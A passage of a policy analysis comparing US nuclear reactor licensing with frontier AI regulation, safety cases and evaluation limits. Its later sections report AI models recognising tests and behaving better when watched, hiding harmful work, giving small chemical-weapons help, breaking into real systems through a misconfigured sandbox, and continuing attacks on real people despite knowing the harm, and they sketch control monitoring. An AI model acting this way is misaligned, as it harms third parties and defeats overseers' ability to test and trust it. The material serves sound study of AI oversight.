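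Deploying many reactors also changes the hazard. If each of 1,000 microreactors had a release once in 10,000 years on average, the fleet would have one every ten years. Each release might be minor, but a cap on the dose from one reactor does not limit how often releases happen across the fleet. A design error would also be present in every reactor built to that design.

### Proving low hazard to earn a lighter review

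Part 57 is circular because an applicant must show that its reactor can do little harm to qualify for a less demanding safety demonstration, and showing this is much of the purpose of the full demonstration. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57*, which is sympathetic to the proposal, describes the entry criteria as restrictive. Oklo faced the same problem in 2020, when it used a disputed claim of no credible release to justify having no safety-related components.

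How serious this is depends on which part of the dose calculation the applicant relies on. A reviewer can check the inventory from the fuel load and planned power, and the distance from a map. If the reactor would meet the limit even with everything in its core released, the applicant has almost nothing left to prove. But by the iodine estimate above, only a reactor of about 7 kilowatts or less would stay below 1 rem at half a mile after a full release. A 10-megawatt microreactor would have to retain more than 99.9 percent of its iodine to meet the same limit.

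Almost every useful microreactor must therefore claim that something holds the fission products in. The NRC could avoid circular reasoning by requiring full evidence for that claim and relaxing its other requirements. If a developer qualifies because of its coated fuel, it should have to test the fuel at accident temperatures and make it under the strictest quality rules, but it might be allowed fewer operators or a simpler emergency plan. The cap on fuel inventory also helps, since it limits the damage if the retention claim is wrong.

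The NRC could make the mistake of accepting a weakly supported dose calculation when deciding whether a reactor qualifies for less demanding licensing, and then using that calculation to justify lighter rules on security, staffing and emergency planning.

### Executive Order 14300 and the 2026 proposals

Part 57 belongs to the "wholesale revision" of NRC rules that President Trump ordered on 23 May 2025 in Executive Order 14300. The order set a national goal of 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, about four times the present figure. It also directed the NRC to enforce its licensing deadlines by capping the hourly fees it charges applicants. If the staff continue a review past the cap, the agency has to pay for the extra work itself, even when the review took longer because a poor application needed careful questioning.

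The order gave the NRC nine months to propose its new rules and 18 months to finish them. The NRC proposed Part 57 about two months late and had not finished it by the second deadline, 23 November. According to gHale, the October rule on designs that the Energy and War Departments have authorised was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order.

Eight proposals had comment periods in July and August. They cover reactor licensing and siting, radiation protection, security, environmental reviews and waste, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, issued in September. The large July proposal also covers emergency cooling and the single-failure criterion. gHale (2026) reports in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* that a further proposal in September would scale earthquake design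 requirements to risk and remove the expiry date from standard design approvals. An approval that never expires saves repeated work, but it also removes a set time for checking whether new evidence has undermined the design.

The Alliance, which supports many of the changes, asked the NRC to add guardrails and to check that the rules work together. The second request matters because most companies will use several of the new rules at once, and a margin that looks generous in one proposal may be used to justify removing a requirement in another.

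### The Reactor Pilot Program

A companion order, 14301, set a goal of having at least three test reactors reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026 under Energy Department authorisation instead of an NRC licence. The department selected 11 projects in August 2025. Five reactors had reached criticality by early August 2026:

| Reactor | Company | First criticality |
|---|---|---|
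| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | Early June |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | June |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | 30 June |
| Aalo-X test reactor | Aalo Atomics | 4 July |
| Groves | Oklo | Announced in early August |

Unity ran under a successor scheme, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The other three reactors that were on time were enough to meet the goal.

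The developer still has to demonstrate safety. It first agrees on a safety approach with the Energy Department, which then reviews a preliminary and a final safety analysis and checks that the plant and staff are ready. The final analysis must cover normal operation and accidents, according to World Nuclear News' *Licensing of US pilot SMRs advances*. The department approved Aalo's final analysis on 30 April, nine weeks before the reactor started.

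Reaching criticality does little to show that a reactor would be safe in an accident. The first four reactors started at zero power, producing almost no heat. *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality* (Patel, 2026) quotes John Wagner, director of Idaho National Laboratory, as saying that this was "not full-power operation". A core that has never made much heat has hardly any decay heat, so these tests could not show whether the cooling works. Aalo ran its test core without the sodium coolant that its power reactor will use.

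The tests are still useful for checking calculations of how neutrons behave. Antares has also run an electrically heated prototype at full thermal power for more than six months. The tests and the prototype provide separate data on the chain reaction and the heat, but they do not show how the two affect each other, which 50.43(e) requires a commercial applicant to demonstrate.

Some developers want to go straight from testing to commercial use. Deep Fission plans to put a 15-megawatt demonstration reactor at the bottom of a mile-deep borehole in Kansas and wants to get an NRC licence for the same unit later, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026). The rock may greatly reduce any dose at the surface, but Deep Fission will have to show how water and gas could move up the hole.

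### The dispute over speed and independence

Supporters of the new rules argue that the NRC has long demanded evidence out of proportion to the risk. Their best example is research reactors, which have operated among students for decades under light regulation without seriously harming the public. The comparison is imperfect because a TRIGA research reactor sits in a pool and often runs for a few hours a day, while a commercial microreactor may run for years at a remote site with few or no staff. A microreactor's developer can't rely on the TRIGA's safety record without showing that the microreactor's fuel and cooling tolerate faults as well as the TRIGA's do.

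Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argue that AI companies' demand for electricity is putting pressure on regulators to approve new designs on unrealistic timetables. They also object to the order's instruction to reconsider how the NRC estimates harm from radiation. The agency assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, even at small doses, and requires companies to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. Guerra and Khlaaf say nobody has a well-tested replacement for either principle. If the NRC assumed less harm from small doses, it could more easily justify higher limits.

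The pilot reactors show that a small test reactor can be built faster than many people expected. Aalo took eight months from breaking ground to a chain reaction. But building fast is separate from proving safety, and no company in the programme has yet shown that a commercial plant can get through an independent safety review at that speed.

The evidence of political pressure on the NRC is stronger than the evidence that this pressure has changed a licensing decision. President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, in June 2025 without giving a specific cause, and the White House now reviews the agency's major rules. Commissioners who could be dismissed over an unwelcome vote have a reason to avoid casting one. But the NRC maintains that it still judges safety for itself, and Greg Halnon, who chairs its advisory committee, publicly endorsed the November rule that narrowed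 the committee's reviews, according to Newsroom America.

Someone can favour lighter rules for small reactors and still object to this pressure. Lighter rules make independence more important, because so much then depends on one judgement about whether a reactor belongs in the low-hazard group. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance has asked the NRC to publish what its staff send to the commissioners and how each commissioner votes. This would take few resources and let outsiders see when commissioners had overruled their engineers.

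## What frontier AI developers must show today

Even the least strict of the new reactor rules require a company to get approval before it starts a reactor. No US or EU statute requires similar approval for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. As of December 2026, these companies must by law assess their models, describe their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but they usually decide for themselves whether the evidence is good enough to release a model.

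A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on vast amounts of data. The laws identify frontier models mainly by how many arithmetic operations this training took.

| | Permission before release? | Who bears the burden? | What evidence counts? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | No | The developer must justify its decision, but the European Commission must establish any breach | Tests and a written report on each model | The Commission |
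| California's SB 53 (in force) | No | The state must prove a violation | The developer's published procedures and reports | Nobody under this law |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | No | The state must prove a violation | Much the same as in California | Nobody under this law |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) | No | The government must justify an order | Company reports, yearly audits and, for the largest companies, a licensed verifier | The Commerce Secretary, for limited periods |
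| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | No | The government must persuade a court | Outside evaluations and the government's own case | A federal court |

### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to substantiate the argument, and the Commission can reject it.

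Under Article 55, the developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. The amendments it proposed in November 2025 were mostly about separate rules for high-risk uses of AI and did not change these dates.

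A code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that does not follow the code must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

A company that signs the safety chapter must define in advance how much risk it will accept, and go ahead only if it finds that the model stays within that limit. It must normally give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. The report must justify the decision to go ahead, describe the safety margins and state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when the model is similar to one the company has already shown to be safe enough.

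This report has much in common with a reactor's safety analysis report. But the developer chooses the acceptable level of risk, and the AI Office does not have to agree before the release. The Commission can later demand documents, test the model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The model stays on the market unless the Commission acts, whereas a new reactor cannot operate until the NRC approves it.

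### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

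When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It must also send that office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which matters because a company may use a model for months before the public can.

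SB 53 does not set a level of safety that a model must reach. A company violates it by, for example, failing to publish what the law requires, departing from its own framework or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The ban on misleading statements resembles the NRC's rule that information must be complete and accurate. A company can weaken its duty to follow its own framework by committing to little in it.

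New York's legislature originally went further, passing a version of the RAISE Act in 2025 that would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state would still have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition of amendments, which became law in March 2026. The amendments removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services.

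According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and all three states' laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill in Congress has been the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

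The July version would require developers to publish the same kinds of documents as in California and to pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow their frameworks. Developers that, over three years, have revenues above $5 billion and spend at least $10 billion on AI development would also have to retain an independent verification organisation to assess whether they had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A reactor applicant cannot make this argument, because the NRC may not excuse inadequate protection on the ground that the public needs the electricity.

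The bill would license the verifiers but not the models. To get a licence, a verifier would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry, and a new official in the Commerce Department would have to find its methods adequate. The official would have to revoke the licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The threat of revocation gives verifiers a reason to be strict, which the Korean firm that falsified the cable tests lacked. But the sponsors' summary includes no requirement that a model receive a favourable assessment before release.

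The Commerce Secretary could stop a model only after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order. The NRC's staff bear the same burden for an order, but the plant's owner must already have demonstrated safety to get its licence.

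Trahan has since published a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it no longer overrides stronger state laws but still sets no binding federal safety standards. They compare it with two newer proposals:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
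- The draft SAFE AI Act, from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

The MONITOR Act comes closest of these bills to the NRC's sequence. Hashim and his co-authors think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. An executive order in June set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A company that takes part can legally ignore the result, although one that wants the government's goodwill may not feel free to. All these bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

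### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. The bill would almost exactly reverse the NRC's arrangement, in which the applicant must demonstrate safety.

Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers' models. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department could not block the model on its own. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the department would have to petition a federal court and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to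 more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The reversal matters most when the evidence is poor:

| What the evidence shows | Application for a reactor licence | AI model under Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence that it is safe enough | Approval | Release |
| Not enough evidence either way | Refusal | Release |
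| Serious harm is likely, but not soon | Refusal | Release |
| Serious harm is likely and imminent | Refusal | The court may block it |

Oklo's first application failed because there was not enough evidence to show whether its reactor was safe. Under this draft, the government would have to prove an imminent disaster to stop an AI developer in the same position, mostly with information that the developer held.

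Two instructions to the court would make the government's task even harder. The judges would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). At Oyster Creek, by contrast, the Third Circuit deferred to the NRC on technical questions. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. In the Fermi 1 case, the law forbade the AEC to consider the company's investment.

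Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that under the draft, the court would weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. He also thought the draft would probably make a court order harder to get than under existing law, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI noted that evaluators could certify themselves, and he expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, complained that the draft would override state laws without creating a federal system that could adapt, since the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

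Like Anthropic's draft, the July version of the FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the government, though critics mostly compared the draft unfavourably with that bill. The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary suspend a model first and justify it afterwards, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model presumably stays available until the government persuades a judge. If the danger is imminent, that delay could make the power useless.

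Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other objections. Hashim also considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI systems that do AI research. He attributes the draft's caution about government power to the company's experience of an administration that had targeted it. That experience is a reason to involve a court, but it does not explain why the court should ignore the evaluators' expertise. In June, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic had itself asked Congress for mandatory independent testing and for government authority to block or delay dangerous releases.

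### What companies do voluntarily

Several developers had safety frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. Each sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The company tests new models against these thresholds. If a model reaches one, or the company cannot rule out that it has, the framework calls for stronger safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests and better protection of the model's weights.

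The developer sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can change the framework. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its earlier promise to hold back a model until the required safeguards were ready, partly because its competitors had not made the same commitment. SB 53 requires a company to follow its published framework, but the company can still revise the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

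On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the White House that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The signatories have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

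The standard these auditors will check the models against is less clear. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, concludes that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on methods that "do not yet exist". A reactor inspector can compare a pipe's resistance with a number engineers derived from an accident analysis. An AI auditor can check whether a company followed its framework, but has no similar basis for judging whether the framework is strict enough.

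### Outside evaluators

Some evaluators now work inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The company compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

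OpenAI followed in November, making agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

The right to publish is very important. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, by contrast, does not show the public its ratings of reactors. An embedded evaluator may also see unfavourable tests that a developer left out of its reports, the kind of evidence that Chubu Electric omitted at Hamaoka. But the developer chooses which evaluators to admit, and neither METR nor the others can stop a release, whereas the NRC can shut down a plant where its resident inspectors work.

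### How to build a safety case for a model

In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues proposed that developers write safety cases, as British nuclear operators already do. They divide a safety case into four parts: an objective, a scope, arguments and evidence.

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model is very unlikely to help anyone carry out a biological attack. The scope might be a model that runs only on the company's own servers with its filters switched on. The developer then breaks the objective into smaller claims, much as engineers do in an event tree. With invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 people a year seriously try to get such help, that 2 percent get past the safeguards, and that one in 1,000 of those then causes a disaster that they could not have caused otherwise:

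1,000 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.02 disasters a year, or one in 50 years

The developer can support the 2 percent figure by paying experts to attack the safeguards. The other two figures rest much more on judgement, so a reviewer would want to know where they came from. If thieves copied the weights and removed the safeguards, the 2 percent would become 100 percent, and the same calculation would give one disaster a year. The safety case therefore also needs evidence about computer security.

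*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make into four kinds: that the model is unable to cause a disaster, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. The argument from inability is the simplest, and Goemans and colleagues worked it out for cyberattacks in 2024. They chose test tasks to represent each way a model might help an attacker, and argued that a model that failed the tasks could not give much help, an argument that no longer works once a model passes.

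For more capable models, Korbak and colleagues sketched an argument from control in 2025. Their example is an AI agent that works inside a company and might try to leak data. One team modifies the agent to behave as badly as possible, and another tries to catch it. If the monitoring catches the modified agent often enough, the company can argue that the monitoring would also catch the real one, provided that the real one is no better at evading it. These safety cases are mostly templates and sketches. Google DeepMind goes further and requires a safety case review before it releases a model that has reached one of its thresholds, but the company conducts the review itself.

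### The risk report on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic published something close to a safety case in February 2026, a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of people who relied on it. Anthropic claimed that the risk of the model's own actions contributing to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible".

Anthropic based this partly on tests that had found no sign that the model consistently pursued dangerous goals of its own. The model was better than earlier models at hiding harmful work, but not good enough to carry out a serious plan reliably. Anthropic also relied on its monitoring and security to catch some attempts. It reported unfavourable results too, including cases in which the model knowingly gave small amounts of help with chemical weapons while operating a computer.

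Anthropic decided that this was enough, and the model was already on sale when the report came out. METR reviewed the report and in March agreed with its conclusion but disputed parts of its reasoning. For example, METR worried that the model might have behaved better in some tests because it recognised them as tests. METR also said that some of its confidence came from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident, evidence that could not have existed before the release.

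## Where reactors and general-purpose AI differ

In applying for approval of the AP600 and reporting on Claude Opus 4.6, Westinghouse and Anthropic respectively had to use test results to argue how a product would behave in use. Westinghouse could use physics to work out how results from a small rig should change at full size, and it knew that the water in the rig would flow the same way whether or not anyone was measuring it. An AI developer has neither advantage, but it can do some things that no reactor engineer can, such as repeat a test thousands of times for little money.

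### Neutrons that arrive late

A reactor's power grows when each generation of fissions causes slightly more fissions than the last. Suppose the excess is 0.1 percent. In a light water reactor, a neutron that comes out at the moment of fission takes roughly a ten-thousandth of a second to cause the next fission. If every neutron came out at once, the reactor would go through 10,000 generations in a second, and its power would multiply by

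1.001^10,000 ≈ 22,000

No operator or control rod could respond in time.

Reactors are controllable because about 0.65 percent of the neutrons come out late. Certain fission fragments release them after a delay that ranges from a fraction of a second to more than a minute and averages about 13 seconds. Since the 0.1 percent excess is smaller than 0.65 percent, the chain reaction cannot keep growing without the late neutrons. They stretch the average time between generations to about 0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.085 seconds, or 12 generations a second:

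1.001^12 ≈ 1.012

The power therefore grows by about 1 percent a second. A fuller calculation, which treats the faster and slower fragments separately, gives a quick initial jump of just under a fifth, then growth of nearly 2 percent a second. Even at 2 percent, the power takes more than half a minute to double, which leaves plenty of time to insert a control rod.

Feedback usually stops the growth anyway. Most of the fuel is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons of certain speeds. As the fuel heats up, its atoms vibrate harder and absorb neutrons over a wider range of speeds, so fewer are left to cause fission. Each extra degree Celsius typically lowers the reactivity by about 0.00003, roughly a third of the effect in a TRIGA research reactor. The 0.1 percent excess is gone once the fuel has warmed by

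0.001 ÷ 0.00003 ≈ 33 °C

Other feedbacks can work in the opposite direction, as at Chernobyl, where boiling water raised the power. But engineers can calculate them in advance, and operators can measure several of them at very low power before raising it.

A developer has every weight in its AI model and the exact arithmetic that turns a request into an answer, so in one sense it knows the model better than an engineer knows a reactor. But nobody has found a general way to predict from the weights what the model will do with a new request, short of running it. The growth of a reactor's power depends mainly on a few numbers that engineers can measure separately, whereas a model's behaviour depends on billions of weights that mean little individually. Researchers can forecast fairly well how a model's average error in predicting text will fall as they add data and computing power, but they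 can't tell from that average whether the model will obey an instruction to leave something alone.

Engineers could not predict everything about reactors from physics either. The computer programs of 1971 failed to predict where the emergency cooling water would go in the Semiscale tests. But engineers could then work out which ratios had to stay the same in a larger test rig. AI developers have no accepted ratio they can hold constant so that a small model's behaviour carries over to a large one.

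### How much harm is possible

A 3,000-megawatt reactor holds about 75 million curies of iodine-131, and even the worst accident cannot release more than that. This puts a fixed upper limit on the estimate of how many people an accident could harm, though the number also depends on the wind and on who lives nearby.

An AI model has no equivalent of a reactor's inventory of radioactive material. The harm it could do depends on what users want, which tools they connect and how many copies run at once. The same weights can help with homework or, if connected to a company's network, delete its files. Buhl and colleagues, who proposed safety cases for AI, note that developers typically release frontier models to many people who can use them in open-ended ways.

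Even a single model's ability can vary. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found in mid-2026 that letting AI agents use more computing power on each task changes both their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. A user with a large budget may therefore have a more capable system than the one the developer tested.

A developer can limit some harms by restricting where the model runs, much as the NRC's proposed Part 57 would cap a microreactor's fuel inventory. A model without an internet connection cannot break into a website, but such restrictions can fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which the company's models got into other organisations' systems without permission. The test instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access,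 but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

### How quickly the evidence goes out of date

The NRC initially licenses a power reactor for 40 years, and a plant changes slowly enough that much of its original safety demonstration remains useful. Most of the AP600 test results from the 1990s could still support the AP1000, which received its first US licences in 2012.

AI developers replace their leading models within months. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, tracks their progress with the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) recalls that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR published a new estimate in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).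 The doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year:

2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

Executive Order 14300 allows 18 months for a reactor decision. In that time, the length of tasks that the best AI models can complete would double five times, so it could be 32 times as long by the end of a review as at the start.

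That does not make them 32 times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that equal multiples of task length are not equally hard to achieve. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The individual horizons are also uncertain, partly because in the version METR released in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

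The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. A systematic error in those times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time also matters more to a regulator, because it gives some idea of how soon a safety review will be out of date.

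One remedy is to specify when the evidence stops being valid. In a safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected improvements in the prompts and software that people use with the model. The developer must write a new safety case once improvements exceed that allowance.

### Models that recognise tests

Engineers can test the wrong piece of steel or test it at the wrong temperature, but steel does not behave better because it is being tested, whereas an AI model might. A model can pick up clues that it is in a test, and sometimes mentions them in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

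AISI's most important evidence on this subject comes from July 2026, when models in its cybersecurity tests took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 runs of the company's model Claude Mythos 5 were affected. The model had internet access and ran without its usual safeguards. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm had resulted.

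In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). It put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how often they would attack somebody outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried to in 60 percent of runs. Anthropic's newer models tried far less often, and one of them never did.

The newer models were also much more likely to recognise that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the apparent progress came from the newer models being safer and how much came from their being better at spotting the test.

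A model that recognises a simulation can also look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted an attack in 32 percent of runs, but in 89 percent it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. It might act differently when the results are real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem. This is sensible because in July Mythos 5 described its real targets as simulated.

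Asking a model whether an attack would cause harm does not settle whether it would carry out the attack. Mythos 5 often continued an attack in situations where it answered, when researchers asked separately, that the attack would harm real people. Five other models showed the same gap between answers and actions.

Recognising tests can greatly lower a model's measured failure rate. Suppose a model misbehaves once in every 1,000 real tasks, but recognises 90 percent of tests and never misbehaves in those. Its measured failure rate will be one in 10,000, a tenth of the real rate. Running more of the same tests will only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

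More realistic tests would help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated tasks that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from records of real use. Evaluators will have to repeat that check with each new model, since a better model may detect clues that its predecessor missed.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a developer runs *n* independent trials without a single failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95 percent confidence limit is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5 percent. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*pn*), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. This gives the same limit as for reactor-years without an accident:

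*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last column below assumes a service that handles a million tasks a day.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Supporting a claim of one failure in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. To support an accident rate of one in a million per reactor-year, the 94 US reactors would have to run for about 32,000 years without an accident. An AI developer could run three million short trials in days, so it has a large advantage in the number of trials it can run.

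The bound holds only if the trials represent real use, which is much harder to arrange. The trials have to resemble the mix of requests that users will send, and the model must not behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Deliberate misuse is a further problem because an attacker does not choose requests at random. If one request in a million gets past the safeguards, random testing will rarely find it, but an attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly.

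Counting trials also cannot directly support claims about catastrophes. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses an illustrative limit of one in ten million a year on the chance that a model causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Nobody can run trials of such an event, so the developer has to infer the risk from smaller claims that it can test.

### What is easier with AI

Accident investigators almost never get direct evidence of what would have changed the outcome. After Three Mile Island, for example, nobody could rerun the accident with a better indicator light. Järviniemi and colleagues could do something close to this with Mythos 5. They restarted the model from a summary of its work just before the attack, changed what the summary contained, and let the model continue in a simulation. When they added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the target was a real person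 with no part in the exercise, the model still continued the attack in every run. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Copies of a model are also identical, unlike reactors built to the same design. Inspectors had to check the cables in both Vogtle 3 and Vogtle 4, which share a design. A test of a model's weights applies to every copy, although the filters and tools around each copy may differ.

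AI systems can also leave unusually complete records. When Anthropic looked for incidents like the four break-ins, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found no other case as serious. But its original search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four incidents because it left out a set of tests that also had internet access.

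Hard new tests are expensive to make, though repeating an existing test is cheap. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks that would each take a specialist 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task to find out how hard it is would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

A developer can release a model gradually, perhaps starting with a few hundred users, and switch it off within hours if something goes wrong, whereas a reactor still needs cooling for weeks after shutdown. But a small release will miss rare failures, since 3,000 tasks without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one in 1,000. A developer also cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. AISI found in 2026 that leading models with published weights performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models released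 four to seven months earlier. If a company withdraws a closed model because of what it can do, a model with published weights may have similar abilities about half a year later, and nobody will be able to withdraw it.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Reactor operators rely on a limited set of instruments, whereas an AI developer can record every number inside a model while it runs. Finding out what the numbers mean is harder, and is the aim of interpretability research.

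Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one current tool, an improved version of Anthropic's Jacobian lens. It estimates how small changes in the activity partway through the model would affect its later output, averages this over many examples, and uses the result to translate the activity into words. For example, if someone asks which currency people use in the country where the Creusot forge stands, the readout might show "France" before the model outputs "euro". The improved version shows these intermediate steps more reliably, partly by discarding groups of examples that give poor readouts and filtering out spurious words.

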